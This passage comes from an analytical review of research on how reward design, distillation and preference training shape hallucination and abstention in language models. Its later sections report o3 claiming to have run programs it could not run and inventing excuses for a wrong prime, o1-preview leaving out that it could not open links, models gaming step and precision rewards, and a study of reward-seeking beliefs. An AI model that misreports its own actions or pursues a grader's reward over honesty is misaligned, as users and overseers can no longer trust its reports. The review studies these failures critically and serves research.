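With TruthRL, Llama gave 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than with the correctness reward. It would have lost about 18 right answers if it had declined the same number of questions at random, so its refusals were selective. Qwen lost more right answers than Llama did, 10 per hundred questions, which was about a third of its right answers.

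The reward for abstaining also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Under TruthRL's rule, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, and abstaining earns 0. *TIAR* (2026) points out that answering is therefore better only if $p$ is above 50%. If abstaining earns $a$ instead, the threshold is $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values of $a$ with Llama, this time with retrieved documents, on CRAG, one of the four sets.

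| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose as the reward for it increased, as the incentive argument predicts. The argument also predicts that when the threshold moves from 50% to 75%, the model should withhold answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. Llama withheld 9.7 more answers per hundred questions, of which 6.1 would have been right and 3.6 wrong, so about 63% would have been right. The step from 25% to 50% fits the prediction less well, because only about 13% of the withheld answers would have been right. Each row comes from a separate training run, so these comparisons are rough.

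Rewards of this kind can also make a model refuse too much. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when the attempts at a hard question often include wrong answers and refusals but no correct answers. The refusals score best, so the model learns to refuse before it finds the correct answers it could have learned to give. Once every attempt at a question is a refusal, they all score the same and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. A scoring rule can make abstention the best choice in the right cases and still fail to teach a model to abstain only in those cases.

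Several 2026 methods try to avoid this problem by adjusting the reward. *TIAR* gives abstaining a reward of +1 if every attempt at the question fails, and −1 if every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, and lowers the reward for refusing when too many responses in a batch are refusals. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) comes closest to what Kalai and colleagues proposed. It trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states, whereas training with a fixed penalty gives a model only one level of caution. It reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities.

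### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could instead answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns an average of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. Stating 60% earns 0.36, the most that any value of $q$ can earn. In general, a model that states its true chance $p$ earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, because that earns 0.

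Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. Ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, gave 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 0.37 between confidence and accuracy. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy and cut the gap to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.21 with RLCR, so the RLCR model was still badly overconfident on unfamiliar material.

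RLCR's responses were also longer, averaging 249 tokens compared with 92, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, they averaged 113 tokens, and the gap grew to 0.09. A version trained on mathematics after a short supervised warm-up was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same idea and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

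*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also found that correctness rewards raise confidence. Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variation in confidence between answers shrank from 0.006 to about 0.001, so users can learn less from comparing them. The existing calibration methods tested in the paper improved calibration but reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Less able to tell, or more willing to answer?

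Rewarding correct answers might make a model more likely to answer without affecting its ability to distinguish recall from inference. If so, information about its uncertainty should remain in the model after training, even when its answers don't show it.

Damani and colleagues' results partly fit this. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence scored 0.50 at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is chance. The probability it gave to the words of its answer scored 0.72, so the model had useful information that its stated confidence didn't reflect. But stated confidence was already close to chance before the training, at 0.54. After training on mathematics, the probability of the answer was also close to chance, at 0.52.

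Models also seem to recognise some unanswerable questions that they go on to answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or faulty information, and told them to reply "I don't know" when a problem had no solution. The models gave that reply to 17% to 54% of the problems. Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed chains of thought at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the chains that had never reached a conclusion, the model abstained correctly at one of these points. It could often explain what was wrong with the problem too, though the request for an explanation told it that the problem was unanswerable.

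Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning chain. When Liu and colleagues used this signal to decide when to encourage abstention, the models abstained on 61% to 78% of the unanswerable problems, and accuracy on the answerable ones fell by at most 2.5 points. These results suggest that the models' main problem was a tendency to answer even when their internal activity indicated that a problem was unanswerable.

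Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of training that rewarded correct answers. At each checkpoint, they measured how well a classifier could detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. The clearest internal change was at the final answer, where a classifier could easily tell early checkpoints from late ones. At least in this small model, training changed the answering stage but not how the model represented mistakes.

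Comparisons between released models are less consistent. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back from tasks they shouldn't carry out. From one DeepSeek generation to the next, the models became more willing to act but stayed about as good at telling which tasks they should carry out. GPT-5.5 was also more willing to act than GPT-5.4, but it was better at telling which tasks it should carry out. Neither comparison isolates the effect of rewarding correct answers.

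Post-training can change more than a model's willingness to give a particular answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but their answers separated them worse on average after post-training than before. A greater readiness to give one answer couldn't by itself cause this decline. On negated statements, post-training instead helped models use information about truth that their answers had not reflected. In the two models that Laubrock could follow stage by stage, the change in authorship judgments came from supervised training, not from rewarding correct answers.

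Most of this evidence concerns unanswerable questions, reasoning mistakes or texts in the context. A missing number is visible in the question, but a question about a chemist's birthplace doesn't show whether the model's weights contain the answer. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that on factual questions, models' confidence mostly reflects how hard the question looks, which varies little between models. A model could learn to decline obscure questions because they look hard, without being able to tell whether it has stored the answers.

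*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gets closer to the difference between recall and inference by separating hallucinations that draw on real associations with the subject from those that don't. After a Llama model was trained to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to hallucinations without such associations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of the other kind. Training directly on hallucinations based on real associations raised the 28% only to 33%. The Leeds answer is one of these, because the model guesses the birthplace from a university it does remember. A reward for abstaining may do little to prevent such guesses, since the model may never have been able to tell them from recall.

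## What happens when only the final answer is graded?

Rewarding correct answers can also reinforce guesses that the user never sees, because training adjusts the probability of every word in an attempt, including the chain of thought, which an outcome reward doesn't check.

Suppose a training question asks in which country the little-known chemist first went to university. She studied in Leeds but was born in Dublin, so the correct answer is England. Two of the model's 16 attempts go like this:

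- "She was born in Leeds, so she probably studied there." Answer: England.
- "She was born in Dublin, so she probably studied there." Answer: Ireland.

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, DeepSeek's group scoring gives every word of the first attempt a score of +1.73 and every word of the second −0.58. Training therefore makes the false birthplace in the first attempt more probable and the true birthplace in the second less probable.

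Training strengthens a false claim when it appears mostly in correct attempts, either because it helped produce the answer or by luck. With only 16 attempts and many possible falsehoods, this will often happen by luck. Training has almost no net effect on a falsehood that appears in all 16 attempts, because the scores in a group add up to zero.

### When a model learns its own guesses

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* tests this. The experimenters trained six open models with group scoring on 3,609 questions, using trivia in one set of runs and questions about a collection of stories and articles in another. They extracted false claims that the models made on the way to correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the claim as one option. They then compared how often the model chose that claim before and after the training step that rewarded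 it.

After training, the models chose the rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often. They chose false claims from questions they never trained on 0.17 points more often. A second pass of training didn't remove the learned falsehoods, and a standard penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

Retracting a claim didn't help either. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then correct itself and answer correctly, but the reward still applies to the sentence about Arizona. In the trivia runs, retracted and unretracted claims differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect was strongest on hard questions. This fits the scoring rule, which gives each correct attempt a higher score when fewer attempts succeed.

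When the experimenters added "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training with the reward. So besides leaving refusals unrewarded, this kind of training may weaken abstention by making particular falsehoods seem familiar.

The control claims came from questions not used in training, so some of the rise could come from training on a topic rather than from rewarding the claim. False claims from incorrect attempts at the training questions would be a better control. Those claims get negative scores, and if training suppresses them, the total number of false claims a model rates as likely could rise by less than the 4.83-point figure suggests, or not at all. A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure how often a model would make the claim unprompted.

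Still, the result blurs the line between inference and recall. Before training, "born in Leeds" was a guess. After the model has trained on text that states it, the weights may encode the claim, so producing it again would be recall by the definition used here. A test such as Calderon and colleagues' completion task could show that the claim is encoded, but not that it began as the model's own guess.

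### Li and Ng's three causes

Li and Ng (2025) make the best-known theoretical case against outcome rewards in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on three tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese, and their version of HaluEval asks which of two answers is correct. The reasoning model did worse in all six pairs. The table shows three of these pairs, plus GPT-4o and o1, which Li and Ng tested separately. Higher scores are better.

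| Models compared | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-distilled 7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-distilled 8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Li and Ng derive three causes from the mathematics of a reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The first is noise in the training updates. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, and a correct answer pushes the weights by $v$, then the variance of the update is

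$$\text{Var} = p(1-p)\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

This variance shrinks towards zero as $p$ gets smaller, from $0.25\lVert v\rVert^2$ at $p = 0.5$ to about $0.01\lVert v\rVert^2$ at $p = 0.01$, although they describe it as extremely high when $p$ is small. The ratio of the variance to the square of the average update, $(1-p)/p$, grows from 1 to 99 over the same range. Learning from rare successes is therefore erratic, but that doesn't explain why it would produce falsehoods in particular.

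Their second cause is randomness. A model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare correct ones, and varied answers include more false ones. This is a reason to explore during training, but it doesn't show that the finished model stays more random. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found the opposite tendency: rewarding correctness made its model more confident.

The third cause is that a model can get stuck. If it always gives the same wrong answer to a question, it never receives a reward, so training doesn't push it towards the right one. This explains why some errors persist through training, but not why the model makes new errors on questions it used to get right.

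The data fit the theory poorly in other ways too. Four of the six reasoning models were distilled from R1, meaning they learned by imitating its output, and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Yet the two distilled models in the table lost far more than R1 did. OpenAI's o1, which had reinforcement learning, beat GPT-4o on all three tests. Some of the low scores may not reflect factual knowledge. Random guessing would score about 50% on HaluEval's two-way choice, so one distilled model's score of 11.6% suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

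Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to a faulty reasoning step. This supports the idea that faulty steps matter, although they didn't examine questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong. Hu and colleagues present Li and Ng's results as conflicting with those of Yao and colleagues, who found that full reasoning training improved factual accuracy. Both papers compare V3 with R1. R1 did better on Yao and colleagues' factual questions but worse on Li and Ng's tests, so the choice of test explains at least part of the disagreement.

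### Grading every sentence

Li and Ng's remedy scores each sentence of the reasoning. Each training question comes with Wikipedia passages, and a checking model gives a sentence +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The method adds the average of these scores to the reward for the answer. It also reverses the training signal for contradicted sentences in successful attempts, making them less probable, and for supported sentences in failed attempts, making them more probable.

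Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B's scores rose from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA, from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval and from 39.5 to 52.0 on HalluQA. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Ordinary training on the same questions could have produced some of these gains, so the ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, are more informative. In ablations of one model, on HaluEval and one mathematics test, the full method beat both an answer-only reward and a version that added the sentence scores without reversing any signals. HaluEval scores stopped improving beyond 2,000 factual questions, and with 8,000 the mathematics scores fell.

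Because of the zero score, the method can still reinforce unsupported guesses, which matters for source monitoring. If the Wikipedia passages give the chemist's birthplace as Dublin, the method penalises "born in Leeds". If they don't mention her birthplace, the sentence scores 0 and keeps the positive signal from the correct answer.

Sentence-level rewards can also encourage padding. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares answer rewards, step rewards and mixtures of the two in small mathematics models. It scores a chain by the share of its steps that are correct, so a chain with three correct steps and one wrong one gets 0.75, but adding six trivial correct steps would raise the score to 0.9. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a model rewarded for steps that fit the source text wrote correct sentences that contributed nothing to the reasoning, and the experimenters had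 to add a penalty for uninformative steps.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), however, tested such rewards on three model sizes and two datasets, using several ways to divide a chain into steps and several ways to score them. None gave a useful training signal, and the plausible ones suited only one kind of task. Retracted claims are another problem. Penalising every false statement could stop a model from considering ideas and rejecting them, but leaving retracted ones unpenalised lets the model learn them.

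### Long answers

Unlike a short factual answer, which is right or wrong as a whole, a biography may contain forty true claims and ten false ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on six sets of questions that call for long answers. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and looked for support in web search results. Precision, the share of claims that were supported, was 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 44.7% for the reasoning model R1. It was 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

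QwQ at least gave more supported facts per answer than Qwen (27.3 compared with 21.9). R1 gave fewer than V3 (27.0 compared with 30.7), so more detail can't explain its lower precision.

Rewarding precision alone lets a model raise its score by leaving things out. An answer consisting of one true claim is 100% precise, while an answer with 40 true claims out of 50 is 80% precise. A model can also change the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of Chen and colleagues' model said that he was an immigration lawyer, then filled the rest of its answer with correct facts about immigration law.

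Their reward therefore has three parts. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, it is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where $B$ is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. Badly formatted responses get −1. Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most precise answers, then used reinforcement learning with different weights. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

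| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

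The main result, a fall of 23.1 percentage points in the share of unsupported claims, comes from the precision-and-relevance version, which gives detail no weight. The first stage of training had already produced 10.9 points of that fall. In this experiment, rewarding precision alone made the answers less relevant but didn't shorten them, perhaps because adding 1 to $T$ puts very short answers at a disadvantage.

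Chen and colleagues suggest that existing reasoning models do badly because their training focuses on mathematics and code. Their experiment shows that a different reward can reduce unsupported claims, but it doesn't show that the usual reward caused them. Their checker reads only the answer, so their training doesn't penalize false claims in the chain of thought either. No humans checked the results, and versions of the same checker supplied both the reward and the final scores.

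### Imitating a teacher that knows more

Distillation can teach a student to write "I recall" about facts that its weights don't store. Suppose the teacher's chain about a chemist includes the sentence "I recall that she was born in Dublin." Training lowers the student's loss on the word "Dublin", $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the student gives that word. If the student learns only that a large Irish city tends to follow such words, $q$ might rise from 0.01 to 0.1 and the loss fall from 4.6 to 2.3. The student has then learned the phrasing without learning the birthplace, and it will use the same phrasing about other chemists.

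An earlier experiment tested what happens when training includes facts that a model doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times in different ways. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, then varied the share of unknown facts in its training set.

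The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. When every training fact was unknown, test accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after full training. On test facts that the original model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Stopping early avoided most of this damage. When the training set contained only well-known facts, full training did almost no harm.

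*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model had probably not learned to bluff. The paper tested that explanation with invented places, some with realistic names such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes. If training on unknown facts teaches bluffing, both kinds should do similar damage. With a million invented facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. With 10,000, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more realistic.

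New facts therefore seem to damage old ones that the model represents in a similar way. In the main experiment with real facts, Kaplan and colleagues cut forgetting from about 15 points to 2 by penalising changes to the model's output probabilities while it learned. But they measured only facts the model had known before. A bluffing habit would mostly affect questions the model could never answer, so their results explain the forgetting without ruling out bluffing.

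Neither experiment used chains of thought. A student that sees each chain only a few times may pick up the teacher's phrasing well before it learns many new facts, which would make bluffing a greater danger than forgetting. The tests on reasoning models don't settle this, because either bluffing or forgetting could explain the distilled models' losses in Li and Ng's tests and the drops in accuracy that Yao and colleagues found.

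*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of distillation in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher's probabilities serve as the score. With Qwen3 models and ordinary teachers, a wrong attempt scored better than a correct one for 60% to 66% of the questions on a hard test of specialist knowledge, compared with 35% to 39% in mathematics. When this happens, imitation can push a student towards the wrong answer even if it has already found the right one. The paper also reports overconfident hallucinations in distilled students, but this is less telling because the researchers had deliberately made those students' teachers hard to learn from.

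### Do judges reward confident detail?

Many chat models also go through preference training, in which people or other models choose the better of two responses and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. A judge who can't check a person's birthplace may prefer an answer that names a place to one that expresses doubt.

Chen and colleagues' comparisons show how this could happen. GPT-4o chose QwQ's answers over Qwen2.5's in 68% of cases, although a much smaller share of QwQ's claims were supported. It also chose R1's answers over V3's in 55% of cases, even though R1's were less precise and less detailed, so something other than precision and detail must have influenced its choices. In the researchers' training runs, a high weight on detail raised unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer, even though the detail reward counted only supported claims.

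An AI judge made these choices, and they don't show what human raters prefer or what a model learns from them. Some evidence also points the other way, since abstention mostly improved during preference training in the Tülu 3 checkpoints that Kirichenko and colleagues tested.

### Ranking the training signals

Controlled training runs give the best evidence because the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, whereas released models differ in data, rewards and much else. The table ranks the signals by strength of evidence, strongest first. It includes the reward for guessing because that reward acts in the same training runs.

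| Training signal | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards discourage "I don't know" | Controlled runs with different rewards | Mostly small models |
| Answer rewards strengthen false claims made on the way | Controlled runs on six models | Multiple-choice measure; no claims from failed attempts |
| Imitated reasoning teaches a student to assert facts it doesn't hold | Comparisons of released models; controlled runs only for short answers | Forgetting could explain the same losses |
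| Preference training rewards confident detail | Conjecture, with some support from an AI judge's choices | No test with human raters |
| Noise, randomness and getting stuck cause hallucination | Conjecture from a mathematical argument | Poor fit with the models tested |

Even the top two rows don't establish that better reasoning reduces factual reliability. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for that trade-off in 58 sources, and none showed a specific change that improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability under matched conditions. The review covers work up to August 2026, so it doesn't include the experiment on models that learn their own guesses. That experiment doesn't show the trade-off either. It didn't test reasoning separately, and although the training taught the models more of their own mistakes, it also raised their accuracy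 on new factual questions by an average of 3.2% for trivia and 8.9% for the stories and articles.

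## Why do models describe actions they never took?

A model can make false statements about its own actions as well as about the world. In April 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often told users it had run a program, though it had no tool for running code. In 71 conversations, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

A model that writes a number and then attributes it to a computer program is presenting its own output as external information. If it does this by mistake, it has failed at reality monitoring. But it may instead have the information that no program ran and report one anyway because such answers earn reward.

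### The laptop and the lost prime

Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) at Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations for *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model*. The user's side was written by people in some conversations and by investigator agents, language models instructed to play a user and probe for a behaviour, in the rest. An AI tool then searched the transcripts for anything surprising.

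In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a number and claimed to have checked it with a program, but the number was divisible by 3. When the user objected, o3 blamed a copying error. It then claimed that its program had found a real prime and that the number was lost because it had already closed the program.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and some of OpenAI's GPT models, which don't write a long chain of thought before answering. The reasoning models more often claimed to have used a code tool than the GPT models did. The researchers warn against reading this as a general ranking of the models. They designed the conversations to bring out one kind of false claim, so the results don't show how common such claims are in ordinary use.

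Invented actions may be a separate problem from ordinary factual errors. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows at least one major error in 22.0% of o3's responses, 20.6% of GPT-4o's, and 4.8% of those from GPT-5 Thinking, which was released after o3. The chart doesn't count invented actions separately, so it can't show whether they also became rarer.

### What could produce the claim

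Chowdhury and colleagues suggest several causes, including that o3 learned to work with tools and then had to answer without them. In training, a sentence such as "I ran the code and got 385" would usually have been true, because a program had run and its output was in the context. Without the tool, the model may still be likely to write the same sentence after the same kind of question. A distilled model can learn to write "I recall" from its teacher in much the same way.

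Imagined tool use may also help a model reach correct answers. Suppose a training question asks for the sum of the first ten square numbers. The model has no code tool, but it writes a short program in its chain of thought, works through the loop line by line and ends with "the program prints 385". The answer is correct, and writing out each step probably helped. Because an outcome reward checks only the final answer, it doesn't penalise the false claim that a program printed something, and it can reinforce that claim just as it can reinforce a false birthplace.

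The remaining hypothesis is that the model guesses when the user asks how it got its answer. In the products of the time, the chain of thought was no longer in the context by then, so the model had to reconstruct its steps. A model that has learned to guess rather than abstain will give a plausible account, such as having run a program to check whether a large number was prime.

This resembles what happens when people lose the traces of their own mental work. The earlier formula for human memory was $E = D - O$, or detail minus remembered effort. To use invented numbers, a result that the model worked out at length might have $D = 4$ and $O = 6$, so $E = -2$. Without the chain of thought, $O$ drops to 0 and $E$ rises to 4, above the earlier example's threshold of 3. Garrison and colleagues' participants made this kind of error when they mistook words they had supplied for words they had been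 given. Nobody has shown that models combine detail and effort in this way.

Missing reasoning can't be the whole explanation. A model writes its first reply with its chain of thought still in the context, so a false claim there needs another cause. Even in later turns, the model could check its claim against the list of tools the developer gave it. If the list contains no code tool, the model can't have run code. This would be like the slow check people sometimes make on a vivid memory.

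### Whether models still lose their earlier reasoning

The rules on how much of its earlier reasoning a model can read have changed recently. *Responses API Context Management*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a guide saying that reasoning from older turns wouldn't reach the model even if developers sent it. In June 2026, OpenAI's main guide to reasoning models still said that reasoning was discarded between the steps of a conversation. The current version describes a different default for GPT-5.6.

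Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, gives similar details for Claude models. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, says that some of them start each turn without their earlier reasoning unless the developer's program sends it back.

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | OpenAI leaves it out by default |
| GPT-5.6 family | The model sees it by default, if it is available |
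| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | The model sees it by default, if the developer's program sends it back |
| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 | Anthropic removes it |
| Some open models on Fireworks AI | The model sees it only if the developer's program sends it back |

Even a model that normally keeps its reasoning can lose it partway through a conversation. OpenAI removes it when a conversation moves to another model family or to a less capable model. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI also removes reasoning if someone has edited the messages before it. Anthropic's newest models can read reasoning only from the account that produced it or a linked one. If a developer edits earlier messages, the request fails unless the developer has allowed the system to drop the affected reasoning. In that case, the system reports what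 it dropped, and the model answers without it.

Both companies cite distillation as a reason for such rules. Anthropic says people could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. Rules that protect the reasoning from copying can therefore also leave the model without a record of what it reasoned.

Discarded reasoning was a good candidate explanation for o3's false accounts in later turns. It is a weaker explanation for a recent model in an uninterrupted conversation, because the chain of thought is usually still available.

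### Does strengthening reasoning increase invented tool use?

Transluce compared finished models, which differ in more than their reasoning. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to test whether strengthening reasoning makes invented tool use more common.

The researchers took 296 tools from an existing safety benchmark and had GPT-4o write requests that a model could fulfil only with the right tool. In one test, the model had no tools, but the request told it to use one by name, such as `get_restaurant_address`. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Two people checked that a model couldn't answer the requests from general knowledge. A language model then judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

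The table shows how often this happened before and after each change. The last two rows come from reinforcement learning on tasks where tools were available.

| Model | Change | No tools | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat version → R1-distilled version | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat version → R1-distilled version | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
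| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Trained to call tools without thinking | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Trained to think, then call tools | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |

Every rate rose, but some of the changes are too small to mean much. With 296 requests, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is four responses, and the rise from 46.6% to 50.7% is twelve. Only one of the four comparisons that changed nothing but the thinking setting shows a clear increase, the 20.6-point rise for Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool. The comparisons with distilled models show larger increases but are less controlled. DeepSeek built the distilled Qwen model from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, not from the chat model in the table.

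The last two rows give the best evidence that reasoning matters. Both training runs used the same data, rewards and settings, and differed only in whether the model had to think before calling a tool. But the model that thought first also learned the training task much better. Its validation score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model's rose only to 0.28. The extra invented tools may therefore come from more successful training on tasks where calling a tool was correct, whatever made that training succeed. Comparing the two models at equal validation scores would help separate these explanations.

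In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained the same Qwen model only on school mathematics problems, without tools. The model still invented and misused tools more often as its mathematics improved. This fits Transluce's idea that rewarding correct answers can encourage a model to imagine using a tool it doesn't have. Training with tools may still be part of the cause, because the Qwen model could already call tools before the mathematics training began.

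Yin and colleagues also checked whether the model trained to think and call tools had simply become worse at following instructions. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4. Its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who looked only at these tests would think the agent had improved, even though, when it had no tools, it now invented one for nine out of ten requests.

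These rates include more than false memories of actions. A model that calls a calculator to answer a weather question chooses the wrong tool but doesn't misreport what it did. A model that tries to call a nonexistent tool may still learn from an error message that nothing happened. Only an invented result, such as a temperature from a weather service the model never contacted, is a clear case of source confusion. Some of the failures may also come from trusting the user, since a request that names a tool implies that the tool exists.

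The remedies only partly worked. Yin and colleagues first added an instruction not to use any tool that wasn't explicitly provided. With that instruction, the model trained to think and call tools invented tools in 87.5% of cases, down from 90.2%. If it had merely failed to notice that it had no tools, we might expect the instruction to help more.

They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer responses that used the right tool when it was available and admitted when it was missing. The rate fell to 55.8% without tools and 71.4% with an irrelevant one, but the score on the training task also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. This undid about 60% of the rise in invented and misused tools, along with about half of the improvement in task performance.

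Yin and colleagues tested only two remedies on one model, which is too little evidence for their claim that this trade-off is unavoidable. As described earlier, Song and colleagues restored refusals with a fairly small downside by mixing unanswerable problems into reinforcement learning. The equivalent here would be to mix in tasks with missing tools from the start instead of correcting the model afterwards.

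Yin and colleagues also found that the internal activity of the model trained on mathematics had changed much more on tool requests than on mathematics problems. They interpret this as damage to the way the model handles tools. But they compared tool requests only with mathematics problems, which the model had been trained on. Activity on other unfamiliar requests might have changed just as much, in which case the damage wouldn't be specific to tools.

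### The case for deception

The rival explanation is that the model has the information that it ran nothing and outputs whatever a grader would reward. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes an early example. OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model's chain of thought included the fact that it couldn't access web addresses, but its reply to the user left this out.

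Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI studied this motive in the same family of models as o3. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, without safety training. Their method works like this:

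1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about an imaginary situation. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences.
2. The experimenters train one copy of the checkpoint on each set. The documents describe what the grader and the leadership want but not how a model should behave.
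3. Both copies get the same task. If they behave differently, the beliefs they picked up from the documents are the likely cause.

Setting the grader against the leadership matters because a model that learned only what the grader wants might assume the leadership wants the same thing, and then follow the grader's preference out of loyalty to its developer.

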